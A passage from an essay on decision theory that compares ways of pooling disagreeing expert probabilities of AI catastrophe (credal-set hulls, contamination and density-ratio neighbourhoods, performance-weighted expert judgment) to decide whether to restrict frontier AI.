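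Elkin and Wheeler conclude that a set may be convex but need not be. Stewart and Ojea Quintana use convex sets, but they show that the bare list of estimates passes the same main tests and also keeps every shared judgment of independence. They add that the dispute doesn't matter when the decision rule gives the same answer for both sets. That is true of the choice between restricting frontier AI and doing nothing, because only the highest and lowest estimates affect it.

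### What the hull keeps and what it loses

The hull keeps any bound that all the contributors accept. If everyone puts the danger above 0.1%, every prior in the hull assigns it more than 0.1%. The hull also keeps shared comparisons. If two people agree that catastrophe is more probable than extinction, any weighted average of their estimates keeps that order, even if they agree on nothing else.

The group can also update before or after forming the hull and get the same result, provided that everyone uses the same likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a test result with a likelihood ratio of five moved estimates of 0.5% and 5% to 2.5% and 20.8%, and the hull has those bounds in either order. The order does matter for simple averaging, which gives 12.4% if the group averages first and 11.6% if it updates first. It doesn't matter for a geometric average, but the answer can depend on how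 finely the analyst divides up the possible outcomes. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result for hulls to some other ways of revising probabilities and argue that no method that yields a single probability is as versatile.

The hull doesn't show how many people are behind each estimate. Elkin and Wheeler concede that when nine peers agree and one does not, the reasonable response may be for the outlier to join the majority. A policymaker who sees only the hull can't tell which end the nine support.

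The hull can also fail to reflect what individual contributors have learned. If a tester at an AI company moves from 3% to 12% after seeing confidential results, a hull from 0.01% to 95% doesn't change. Stewart and Ojea Quintana regard this as a strength, because information that only one member has is not yet common ground, and they would want the group to learn through shared inquiry. That makes sense if the company can release the results, but if it can't, the change in the tester's estimate may be the best evidence a government will get, and the hull doesn't reflect it.

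### Two precedents from climate science

Climate researchers have faced a similar problem. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists for the probabilities of major changes to five parts of the climate system under global warming: the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest, and the El Niño cycle. The scientists answered with intervals, so they did not have to claim more precision than they had. Their answers showed large uncertainty but still gave substantial probability to some of the events. Kriegler and colleagues used the answers to deduce conservative lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the changes.

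Useful lower bounds are possible because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't be smaller than the probability of the most likely one. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *The odds of tipping*, almost all the experts thought that warming of more than 4°C would probably melt the Greenland ice sheet completely, though they differed about West Antarctica. Their disagreement about West Antarctica can't lower the bound for at least one of these events below the probability they accept for Greenland. But a few experts dissented about Greenland, and a strict hull would take its lower bound from them.

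The study is encouraging for the restriction on AI because unanimity in favour of acting depends only on the lower bound. Analysts could ask AI experts about several kinds of disaster and bound the chance that at least one happens. But if the list included smaller disasters, the loss from missing one would be lower, and the action threshold would rise.

In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) started from published estimates, as an analyst of AI danger would have to. Their set consisted of probability distributions from several studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They rejected averaging the distributions because the studies were not independent, so nobody knew how to weight them. They also decided against choosing the best one, since the studies had already used the historical temperature record and it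 could not serve as a fresh test of which was right.

Millner and colleagues gave each distribution a subjective weight instead of using the hull or the unanimity rule, and calculated the expected value of a policy under each distribution. To represent a planner's dislike of ambiguity, they applied a function to these values before combining them, so that the distributions under which the policy does worst count for more than their weights alone would imply.

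To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the planner considering the AI restriction gives equal weight to estimates of 0.1% and 1.6%, which average 0.85%. If she acts on the average, she refrains. The unanimity rule does not settle the choice. If she instead squares the expected cost under each estimate before averaging, which is one way of penalising bad results, restricting has the lower score, 0.98 against 1.26 for refraining, so she restricts.

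In the climate model, the value of cutting emissions rose with the planner's aversion to ambiguity. The effect was small if damage rose gently with temperature and very large if damage rose steeply at high temperatures. This precedent supports keeping conflicting estimates separate, but the model used weights, which the inclusive view does not. The climate estimates also had a stronger basis, since each distribution came from a stated model, a statistical method and observations, while most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgments.

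### The two outermost contributors

Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote Robert Nau's objection that a union of opinions can only grow as more people join and ends up reflecting the least informative opinions. A larger pool of experts should, at least sometimes, allow a more precise answer. Nau also complained that the method cannot give more weight to better-informed people.

A single published estimate of AI danger can greatly widen the hull. The hull of the two tournament medians, 0.38% and 3%, has a width of about 8. Adding the usual reading of LeCun's view raises the width to about 310, and adding Yudkowsky's raises it to the full 190,000. A larger sample also tends to include more extreme estimates, so a question can look more uncertain merely because more people have answered it. And someone could publish an estimate below 1% purely to block a unanimous verdict for the restriction.

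Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the objection mistakes the purpose of the set. People who look for common ground should expect to find less of it as the group grows, and they can reduce their uncertainty afterwards by gathering evidence. Gathering evidence helps less with a yes-or-no hypothesis, because evidence that everyone interprets the same way leaves the width unchanged. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also distinguish finding common ground from treating opinions as evidence. They say that an outsider who thinks some experts are better informed than others should reflect that in how she updates on their opinions. A government deciding on the restriction is usually such an outsider, so the hull suits it better when it convenes a joint inquiry than when it has to decide.

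Their other reply is that nobody has to seek consensus with everyone. An analyst can set a rule beforehand for which estimates enter the list, then take the hull of those that qualify. Several such rules sound reasonable before anyone looks at the numbers, and they give different results for the five illustrative values.

| Entry rule | Hull | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Any published estimate | 0.01–95% | Undecided |
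| The question specified a harm and a date | 0.38–25% | Undecided |
| The question also named AI as the cause | 0.38–3% | Undecided |
| A survey or tournament group of people who work on AI or AI safety | 3–25% | Restrict |
| A group with a strong forecasting record | 0.38% only | Refrain |

The last two rules give opposite results, and nothing in the argument for the hull favours either. Fixing the rule in advance would at least stop an analyst from adjusting it to get the answer she wants. Kriegler and colleagues could decide whom to ask before they saw any answers, but when the estimates are already public, an analyst can work out what each rule will produce before she commits to one.

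Restricting entry therefore gives up the claim that every published estimate belongs in the set. A defender could still hold the narrower rule that an analyst should not average or trim the estimates she has admitted, but even that is hard to follow with the available data. The 0.38% and 3% are medians, so each already reduces many opinions to a single number, which is what Levi objected to. A consistent defender would admit the individual forecasts instead, and the seven answers of exactly zero would then permanently fix the lower bound at zero.

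## Building a neighbourhood around a central estimate

An analyst can choose one prior that she can defend, the base prior, and admit every prior close enough to it. Nobody can then widen the set merely by publishing a more extreme estimate. Pericchi describes the aim of robust Bayesian statistics as forming a neighbourhood around a sensible subjective prior. But the analyst has to define "close", and for an improbable event the standard definitions give very different sets.

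### Mixing the base with other priors

Berger and Berliner use the epsilon-contamination class, which contains every mixture of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the base prior, q is some other prior, and ε is the amount of error in the base that the analyst thinks possible. An analyst who sets ε at 0.1 gives her own prior nine-tenths of the weight and lets the remaining tenth go to any other.

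For a yes-or-no event, q is just a number between 0 and 1. If the base probability is *p*, the mixture is smallest when q is 0 and largest when q is 1, so the interval runs

from (1 − ε)*p* to (1 − ε)*p* + ε.

With ε at 0.1, a base of 3% gives a range of 2.7% to 12.7%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 0.34% to 10.3%. The lower bound is a tenth below the base in both cases because the mixture keeps at least 90% of the base probability. The upper bound is almost ten percentage points above either base, which makes it about four times the 3% estimate and 27 times the 0.38% estimate.

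This asymmetry strongly affects the verdict on restricting frontier AI. The upper bound is always at least ε, so any ε of 1% or more rules out a unanimous verdict for refraining from the restriction, even if the base is zero. An analyst who starts at 0.38% keeps her verdict for refraining only while ε is below about 0.6%, whereas one who starts at 3% keeps her verdict for the restriction until ε reaches two-thirds. Extending the range from 0.38% up to the other published estimate, 3%, takes an ε of 2.6%, while extending it from 3% down to 0.38% takes 87%.

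This is partly right. If the analyst has no idea what to believe if her reasoning fails, a very low estimate should be fragile, because even a small chance of failure outweighs it. But the class also lets q be certainty of catastrophe, and she could cap q instead. With a base of 0.38%, ε at 0.1 and q capped at the safety leaders' 25%, the upper bound falls from 10.3% to 2.8%, which is still above the threshold. To reach a verdict for refraining, she would have to cap q at about 6.6%, and she would then be choosing which high estimates to exclude, as she would with a hull.

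### Multiplying the odds

*Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRobertis and Hartigan, 1981) proposed a different kind of neighbourhood, now usually called the density-ratio class. The analyst specifies a lower function L and an upper function U over the possible values of the unknown quantity. A prior belongs to the class if multiplying it by some positive constant makes it lie between L and U everywhere (Walter, 2014, *Density Ratio Class Models and Imprecision*). Because the constant can be any positive number, only the relative sizes of the probabilities matter. A prior's density at one value, divided by its density at another, can't exceed U at the first value divided by L at the second.

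A yes-or-no event has only two outcomes, here danger and no danger, and the odds are the ratio of their probabilities. If L is the base prior and U is *k* times the base prior, the odds can range from the base odds divided by *k* to the base odds multiplied by *k*.

A base probability of 3% has odds of 3 to 97. With *k* at 10, the class allows the odds to vary by a factor of ten in each direction, from 3 to 970 up to 30 to 97, which gives probabilities from 0.31% to 23.6%. The width of this set, measured as the ratio of its highest odds to its lowest, is therefore *k*², or 100. With a base of 0.38%, the probabilities run from 0.04% to 3.7%.

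With the density-ratio class, the results for the two bases are much closer. The verdict for refraining at 0.38% holds until *k* reaches about 2.6, and the verdict for acting at 3% holds until about 3.1. The figures are close because the odds at the two bases differ from the odds at the 1% threshold by similar factors.

*Bayesian Robustness* (Ruggeri, 2018) compares the contamination class with three other neighbourhoods for an event with a low base probability *p*. The first allows the probability of any event to move by up to ε, the second by up to ε times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the third, which has no ε, by up to *p*(1 − *p*). Applying all of these rules to the two tournament medians gives the following intervals.

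| Neighbourhood | Limit on the move from base *p* | Around 0.38% | Around 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | 10 percentage points | 0–10.4% | 0–13% |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | A tenth of *p* down, a tenth of 1 − *p* up | 0.34–10.3% | 2.7–12.7% |
| Proportional, ε = 0.1 | A tenth of *p* or of 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller | 0.34–0.42% | 2.7–3.3% |
| Product | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.001–0.76% | 0.09–5.9% |
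| Density ratio, *k* = 10 | A factor of 10 in odds | 0.04–3.7% | 0.31–23.6% |

An analyst who starts at 0.38% and allows for "10% error" gets a verdict for refraining under the proportional rule but no verdict under contamination, so she needs to specify what the 10% is a percentage of. Odds seem the better scale for AI danger because the published estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and a fixed number of percentage points hides nearly all the disagreement at the low end.

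### What evidence does to the neighbourhood

Updating on shared evidence leaves the width of a yes-or-no set unchanged, and the density-ratio class has the same property for quantities with any number of possible values. Write θ for the unknown quantity and f(x | θ) for the probability of the evidence x if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies every prior in the class by f(x | θ), and it does the same to the two bounding functions. The ratio of the updated functions at any θ that has not been ruled out is therefore

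f(x | θ)U(θ) ÷ f(x | θ)L(θ) = U(θ) ÷ L(θ),

which is the ratio the analyst began with. Walter concludes that there is never enough data for this imprecision to vanish.

Evidence can settle a decision even when the interval stays just as wide in odds. Suppose the analyst with a base of 3% and *k* at 10 sees a safety test result with a likelihood ratio of five in favour of danger. Her base moves to 13.4% and her interval to 1.5–60.7%, still a factor of ten in odds on either side of the base. The whole interval is now above 1%, so she would adopt the restriction under the unanimity rule. Any likelihood ratio above about 3.3 would have been enough. Unanimity against the restriction would require evidence about 31 times as probable without danger as with it. Overwhelming evidence also narrows the interval in percentage points, since a likelihood ratio of 100,000 would leave it between 99.7% and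 almost 100%.

DeRobertis and Hartigan show that something similar happens with continuous quantities. As data accumulate, the range of estimates across the class narrows roughly in proportion to the uncertainty remaining under any one prior. Engineers who start with different views about how often a component fails will reach similar estimates after enough tests. We lack such data on AI catastrophe, and choosing a different class of priors cannot make up for that.

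Some statisticians wanted imprecision to fall with more data. Walter describes models by Frank Coolen in which the analyst moves U towards L as the sample grows. This works, but it breaks the rule that each prior in the set should change only by Bayes' theorem, so the analyst needs some other justification for dropping priors.

*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) credits Larry Wasserman with proving that the density-ratio class is the only class that keeps its form under both updating and marginalisation (averaging over unknown quantities that are not of interest). An analyst can therefore use the updated class as the starting point for the next update, with the same *k*. In *DRclass*, Reichert and Sriwastava give this as a reason for using the class in repeated learning, and provide software for calculating its bounds.

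The ε of a contamination class doesn't carry over in this way. After the same safety test, the interval of 2.7–12.7% becomes 12.2–42.1%. An analyst could describe the new interval as a contamination class, but only with an ε of 0.30 instead of 0.1 and a base of 17.4% instead of the 13.4% she gets by updating her original base.

Contamination can also make irrelevant information look relevant. Suppose the analyst applies it to her joint beliefs about AI danger and the toss of a fair coin, which her base prior treats as unrelated. Her interval for the danger is 2.7–12.7% before the toss and widens to 2.5–20.6% afterwards, whether the coin lands heads or tails. This happens because the tenth of the weight that she left open can go to priors that link the coin to the danger in either direction, so either result can raise or lower the probability of danger. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call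 this dilation in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, and prove that, among neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution, only density-ratio classes are immune to it. In the coin example, the density-ratio class with *k* at 10 gives 0.31–23.6% both before and after the toss.

In a comment on their article, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation adds no uncertainty, because the analyst never knew how the two events were related and the toss only reveals this. That defence works better for a safety test whose meaning people dispute than for a coin. The analyst does have an opinion about the coin, and the contamination class includes priors that contradict it. She can avoid the problem by contaminating only her prior for the danger and keeping the likelihood ratio fixed.

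### Failure rates and other continuous quantities

Statisticians developed contamination classes mainly for continuous quantities, and an analyst of AI danger may need one too, for example if she estimates the rate at which a safeguard fails and works out the risk from that. Let C be the set of values she is asking about, such as all failure rates below some limit. Let P₀ be the probability of C after updating the base prior, and let *m* be the likelihood of the data averaged over the base prior. Finally, let *s* be the highest likelihood of the data at any value inside C, and *t* the highest at any value outside it. If the contamination can be anything at all, the probability of C after the data has these bounds:

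lower bound = (1 − ε)*m*P₀ ÷ [(1 − ε)*m* + ε*t*]

upper bound = [(1 − ε)*m*P₀ + ε*s*] ÷ [(1 − ε)*m* + ε*s*].

The lower bound comes from putting all of the contamination on the single value outside C that best predicts the data, and the upper bound comes from putting it all on the best such value inside C. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality* (Sivaganesan, 1993) traces the study of this range to Peter Huber in 1973, and Berger and Berliner later studied it alongside narrower classes.

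The bounds are loose because the contaminating prior can be a spike, and the analyst in effect chooses where to put it after seeing the data. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) identifies this timing as the reason such bounds can break down, since the worst prior depends on the data observed, and some priors in the set may have made those data extremely improbable. If the data are improbable under the base prior, *m* is small while *s* and *t* may still be large, so the spike dominates even with a weight of only a tenth.

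One of Berger and Berliner's narrower classes requires the whole mixture to be unimodal, with only one peak. Sivaganesan also requires that peak to be in the same place as the base prior's. A spike anywhere else would create a second peak, so the contamination has to spread out over values that predict the data less well. He proves that the upper bound comes from a prior that is flat over one interval and equal to (1 − ε)π₀ everywhere else. The lower bound comes from a prior with at most two flat intervals.

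His example of a failure rate concerns electronic components. The base prior for their average lifetime peaks at 1,000 hours, and the five components tested last a total of 6,500 hours. The analyst wants the probability that the average lifetime exceeds 800 hours, which is equivalent to a failure rate below one per 800 hours of use. The base prior gives about 95%. With ε at 0.1, Sivaganesan's unimodal class gives 91–96%, and the formulas for arbitrary contamination give about 89–96%. Restricting the shape makes little difference here because the test results are close to what the base prior predicted.

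The difference is larger when the data are surprising. In another of his examples, the base prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 2, and the analyst makes one measurement with an error variance of 1. For each reading, he asks how much probability falls in the interval that has 95% probability under the base prior after the data.

| Reading | Unimodal contamination | Arbitrary contamination |
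|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5–95.1% | 86–96% |
| 3 | 86–96% | 55–97% |

The unimodal figures are Sivaganesan's, and those for arbitrary contamination follow from the two formulas. A reading of 3 is only mildly surprising under this base prior, yet arbitrary contamination already allows a probability not far above one half. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out ranges for averages and variances as well as probabilities. In an example Ruggeri reports, the base prior is centred on 0 and the reading is 6, but arbitrary contamination allows the average to be anything from 2.6 to 8.5. Averages above 6 are plainly absurd, because they lie further from the centre of the prior than the measurement does. Allowing only symmetric contaminations with one peak at 0 narrows the range to 2.9–5.9. Ruggeri lists the class of all contaminations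 among those that are easy to compute with but useless, and notes that some meaningful classes are hard to compute with.

The restriction on shape can't tighten the bounds on direct estimates of P(doom), because a yes-or-no hypothesis has only two possible values and so has no curve on which to forbid a second peak. An analyst who wants tighter bounds has to limit q directly or model the probability of catastrophe as depending on continuous quantities, such as a failure rate, whose distributions have a plausible shape.

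### Where the size comes from

Few people could say offhand whether their ε is 0.05 or 0.2, but they may be able to give the lowest and highest probabilities they would accept. For a yes-or-no event, those two numbers determine the class. If the analyst accepts anything from 0.5% to 5%, the contamination class has an ε of 0.045 around a base of 0.52%, and the density-ratio class has a *k* of 3.2 around a base of 1.6%.

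The two sets are identical, but their bases are on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, so an analyst who starts from an interval shouldn't treat either base as the estimate implied by her answers. For a single yes-or-no hypothesis, the choice of class matters only to someone who starts from a base and needs a rule for reaching the bounds.

Pericchi warns that specifying the two bounding functions for continuous quantities can be very difficult. He and Peter Walley suggested using the analyst's own prior as L and a conventional "non-informative" prior, such as a flat line, as U, scaled so that the two touch at the peak of L. According to Walter, the resulting class sensibly becomes less precise as the data move away from the analyst's best guess, and more precise as data accumulate where she expected them.

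*Eliciting density ratio classes* (Rinderknecht, Borsuk and Reichert, 2011) adapts the ordinary method of interviewing experts. An interviewer might usually ask for a single number, such as the failure rate that the expert thinks has a 90% chance of being too high. Here the expert can answer with an interval, such as 2–4%, and does the same for other points on the probability distribution. The interviewer then fits an upper and a lower function around the answers, using a standard shape, ideally one that the expert suggests. The area under the upper function divided by the area under the lower one measures the size of the density ratio class.

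That ratio reflects how wide the expert's intervals are, how much the answers scatter, and which shapes the interviewer fitted. The expert states doubt directly only through the width of the intervals. A large ratio could also mean the answers don't fit the chosen curve. In the applications Walter reviews, the imprecision remained high after the data came in.

The method also does not address disagreement *between* experts. If LeCun and Yudkowsky each gave a narrow interval, the interviewer would have two small classes of priors that are far apart.

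### A neighbourhood of the average

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, start from many experts instead of one. Their central estimate is the equally weighted average of the experts' probabilities. They also include other weighted averages if the weights are not too far from equal.

With N experts, this Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each expert's weight and the equal weight, 1/N. The set contains the averages whose distance is at most *b*. When *b* is 0, the set contains only the equal-weight average. When *b* is at its maximum, √((N − 1)/N), any one expert can receive all the weight, and the set is the full hull.

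Intermediate values of *b* limit the influence of any group of experts. A group of size *n* can receive a total weight of at most

*n*/N + *b*√(*n*(N − *n*)/N),

or 1 if that is smaller. The hull has no such limit. For the five illustrative values, the equal-weight average is 24.7%, and the set grows as follows.

| *b* | Most weight on one estimate | Interval | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24.7% only | Restrict |
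| 0.1 | 29% | 16.5–32.8% | Restrict |
| 0.2 | 38% | 8.4–40.9% | Restrict |
| 0.3 | 47% | 2.9–49.1% | Restrict |
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.75–57.2% | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.34–65.3% | Undecided |
| 0.89 | 100% | 0.01–95% | Undecided |

The verdict changes at a *b* of about 0.37, where the three lowest estimates can take all the weight and the 25% and 95% estimates can take none. The case for the restriction would therefore remain unanimous unless a government was willing to ignore the two highest estimates completely.

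This apparently strong support for acting comes largely from the arithmetic of averaging, since Yudkowsky's 95% contributes 19 of the 24.7 percentage points. Without it, the average of the other four estimates is 7.1%, and without the safety leaders' 25% as well, the average of the remaining three is 1.1%. Replacing the lowest estimate, 0.01%, with zero would lower the original average by only 0.002 points. An equally weighted average is therefore far more sensitive to unusually high estimates than to unusually low ones.

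Athanassoglou and Bosetti credit an anonymous referee with another difficulty. Suppose one expert says the water in a container is freezing, another says it is boiling, and one of them must be right. A small *b* admits only averages that imply tepid water, the one possibility both experts reject. In the table, the set for a *b* of 0.1 contains only one of the five published values. Athanassoglou and Bosetti advise using a *b* large enough to include each expert's unmixed opinion in such cases, or using a different framework.

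They tested the method on public research into solar power. Of 16 European experts, 14 gave usable probabilities for the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if the European Union kept its research budget constant, raised it by half or doubled it. When the experts were weighted equally, the expected net benefit was about $1.4 billion for the current budget, $7.8 billion for the smaller increase and $20 billion for doubling. Across all possible weightings, the expected result of doubling ranged from a loss of $7.35 billion to a gain of $70.9 billion.

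Athanassoglou and Bosetti scored each budget by a weighted average of its best and worst expected results, instead of requiring unanimity. A more pessimistic decision-maker puts more weight on the worst result. Doubling the budget ranked first for most combinations of *b* and pessimism. The current budget ranked first only when both were very high, and the smaller increase never did. But the result depended on most experts being optimistic about doubling. When the method was applied to three dissenting experts alone, doubling never ranked first.

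### Who chooses the base and the radius?

A sceptic can object that the neighbourhood approach only moves the dispute. People who couldn't agree on a prior are unlikely to agree on a base, and they must now also agree on ε, *k* or *b*. Athanassoglou and Bosetti accept that *b* may have no objectively correct value. They recommend calculating the results over a reasonable range, which an analyst can report as a curve. They add that even someone who rejects sets of priors can read the curve as a sensitivity test. If a small departure from equal weights changes the recommendation, the weights need more thought.

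For a yes-or-no decision, the analyst can summarise the curve by reporting only the value of ε or *k* at which the priors in the set stop agreeing on a verdict. Enlarging the set further cannot restore agreement, because each larger set contains the smaller ones. According to *Local Robustness And Influence*, contamination classes are nested in this way as ε rises if the permitted contaminations form a convex class. Density-ratio classes around the same base are also nested as *k* rises.

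| Base | Verdict at the base | Lost when ε reaches | Lost when *k* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Refrain | 1.0% | 101 |
| 0.38% | Refrain | 0.6% | 2.6 |
| 3% | Restrict | 67% | 3.1 |
| 25% | Restrict | 96% | 33 |
| 95% | Restrict | 99% | 1,900 |

This answers the complaint about the radius well, because a minister doesn't need to settle on a value of *k*. She can ask whether a reasonable person might hold odds a third as high as those implied by her advisers' 3%. The superforecasters' odds are about an eighth as high, so she would have to explain why she rejects their figure before calling the decision robust. It takes a separate calculation to find how often a given radius leaves a decision unsettled.

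But the reply helps much less with the base. Below a *k* of about 2.6, neighbourhoods around 0.38% and 3% lead to opposite verdicts, and above about 3.1 neither leads to a verdict. Drawing both curves shows this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Berger and Berliner also studied choosing a prior from the class by how well it fits the data, but that requires data that distinguish between the candidates.

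The choice of class needs as much scrutiny as the base. Statisticians often use an ε of 0.1 in their examples, where it is a harmless convention. With a 1% action threshold, however, that ε makes a verdict for refraining impossible, whatever the base. An analyst who prefers contamination should say so and defend the asymmetry, or report the density-ratio result beside it.

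## Selecting or weighting estimates by expertise

An analyst must choose which estimates to include in a hull or which to use as the base of a neighbourhood, so either method requires deciding whose opinion counts. One answer is to choose estimates by the competence of their sources. A patient with chest pain can't check a cardiologist's reasoning, but she can check his training and results. Similarly, a minister who can't follow the technical arguments about AI could find out which forecasters have been right before.

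This view suits the individual reading of a credal set, under which each prior must be a sensible opinion for someone with the available information. Competence is evidence that a person's opinion is sensible, and it is often easier to check than the opinion. The rule would also stop people from blocking a verdict merely by publishing an extreme number, because they would first have to show that they can forecast.

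### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method for quantifying experts' competence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the model and tests it on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts.

The analyst first asks the experts seed questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later. The recent studies each used between 7 and 17 seed questions. For each question, an expert gives a range of values and the probability that the true value lies within it.

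The analyst then calculates two scores. The first, calibration, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy, is the probability that someone whose stated ranges were correct would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities and two of the true values fall outside. If each interval really had a 90% chance of containing the truth, two or more misses would happen about 26% of the time, so the score is 0.26. Seven or more misses would happen about once in 110,000 times. (The full calculation uses more points on each expert's distribution, but the idea is the same.)

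The second score, information, rewards narrow answers. It compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually flat, over the whole range of plausible answers. If a 90% interval covers a fraction *f* of that range, and the expert spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, the score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/*f*) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − *f*)).

An interval that covers nine-tenths of the range scores zero, one that covers half scores 0.37, and one that covers a tenth scores 1.76.

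Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the expert's statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions she cares about. The following example uses three invented forecasters and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Forecaster | Misses on ten seed questions | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Probability of AI catastrophe |
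|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.097 | 44% | 0.38% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 1.76 | 0.123 | 56% | 3% |
| C | 7 | 0.000009 | 1.76 | 0.000016 | 0 | 25% |

B gets more weight than A because B's intervals are much narrower, even though they miss more often. C's intervals are as narrow as B's, but they miss so often that C would get only about one part in 14,000 of the weight even without a cut-off.

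### From weights to a set

The weighted average of A's and B's estimates is about 1.8%, which favours the restriction on frontier AI. But an average is a single number, so weights alone don't give the analyst a credal set. She can get one by including the estimates of everyone who passes the cut-off, regardless of how well they passed. That set runs from 0.38% to 3% and leaves the decision unsettled.

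She could also use a range of weights. If she thinks the seed questions justify giving B anything from 40% to 70%, the averages run from 1.4% to 2.2%, and all of them favour the restriction. The average would fall below the 1% threshold only if B's weight were below about 24%. This approach resembles Athanassoglou and Bosetti's neighbourhood of the average, except that the central weights come from performance. It has the same weakness, since neither forecaster's own estimate lies between 1.4% and 2.2%.

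The bounds of the first kind of set depend almost entirely on the cut-off. Without one, C's 25% becomes the upper bound, however small C's weight. Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.1 excludes B as well as C, leaving only the estimate of 0.38%, which favours refraining. The analyst therefore needs a reason for her cut-off that doesn't depend on the verdict.

Cooke's own reason for the cut-off does not suit a set of priors. In the usual version of the model, the analyst picks the cut-off that makes the weighted average score best on the seed questions, which can exclude almost every expert. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used combination scored the same as the best single expert, and one of those panels had 21 members. In such cases, a credal set made from the remaining experts would contain one opinion, which defeats the purpose of having a set.

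A fixed cut-off of 5%, the conventional level for rejecting a hypothesis, would be easier to defend, but even the expert with the highest combined score would have failed it in seven of the 33 studies.

### Whether performance weights improve forecasts

The true answers to the questions of interest are rarely available, so researchers test the model on the seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the seed questions, but this test favors performance weights because the same questions determined them.

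In a harder test, they calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that favourable would happen about once in a thousand times. Performance weighting did worst in a San Diego study, where equal weights did better no matter how many questions were used to calculate the performance weights.

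Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time from 14 older studies and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. For example, suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. An analyst who weights the experts by how well they predicted the tosses would weight them equally. If she removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives only a 32% chance to the tail she removed. The same happens in reverse when she removes a head.

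Cooke is testing his own model with the score that the model maximises. On new questions, performance weights gave answers about twice as informative as equal weights did, but their statistical accuracy was somewhat lower. Colson and Cooke reasonably call the loss small, because statistical accuracy often varies ten-thousandfold within a panel. However, the gain comes from narrower distributions, and an analyst who uses a set of priors because she fears false precision should hesitate to trade any accuracy for narrowness.

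### Status as a substitute for scores

Most lists of AI experts are based on reputation, because nobody has asked the people on them any seed questions. For its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute recruits the prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, including highly cited scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Choosing experts this way is sensible for learning what influential people think, but poor for identifying who is accurate.

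*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people regarded as experts perform better, using 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, then answered five to ten factual questions in their field. They agreed closely about who was most expert, even when they had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. The ratings tended to follow years of experience and, less consistently, publications and qualifications.

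The ratings predicted accuracy poorly. None of their correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, either before or after the participants discussed their answers. The participant with the highest status often did worse than the group's average after discussion, but in one workshop came second and slightly beat the average.

Burgman and colleagues show that status is an unreliable guide to accuracy, but not that it is worthless. Each workshop had between 13 and 25 people, so only a strong correlation would have been significant, and after discussion the more respected participants were closer to the truth in five of the six groups. Mark Burgman later drew a firmer conclusion from an experiment with the US intelligence service, telling the Cambridge Blog that the only useful guide was a person's earlier performance on similar questions.

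### Short-run accuracy and AI catastrophe

Nobody has a track record of forecasting questions similar to AI catastrophe. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained, but they couldn't learn this way from forecasts about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes slow feedback as a basic problem with using forecasting tournaments for such risks, and notes that it is hard to find short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome.

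The best available substitute comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants forecast near-term events as well as extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. These 38 covered AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so they could serve as seed questions for the risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the groups did.

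Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and it was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

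The groups differed more on AI. In four cases the institute compared the probabilities that each had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
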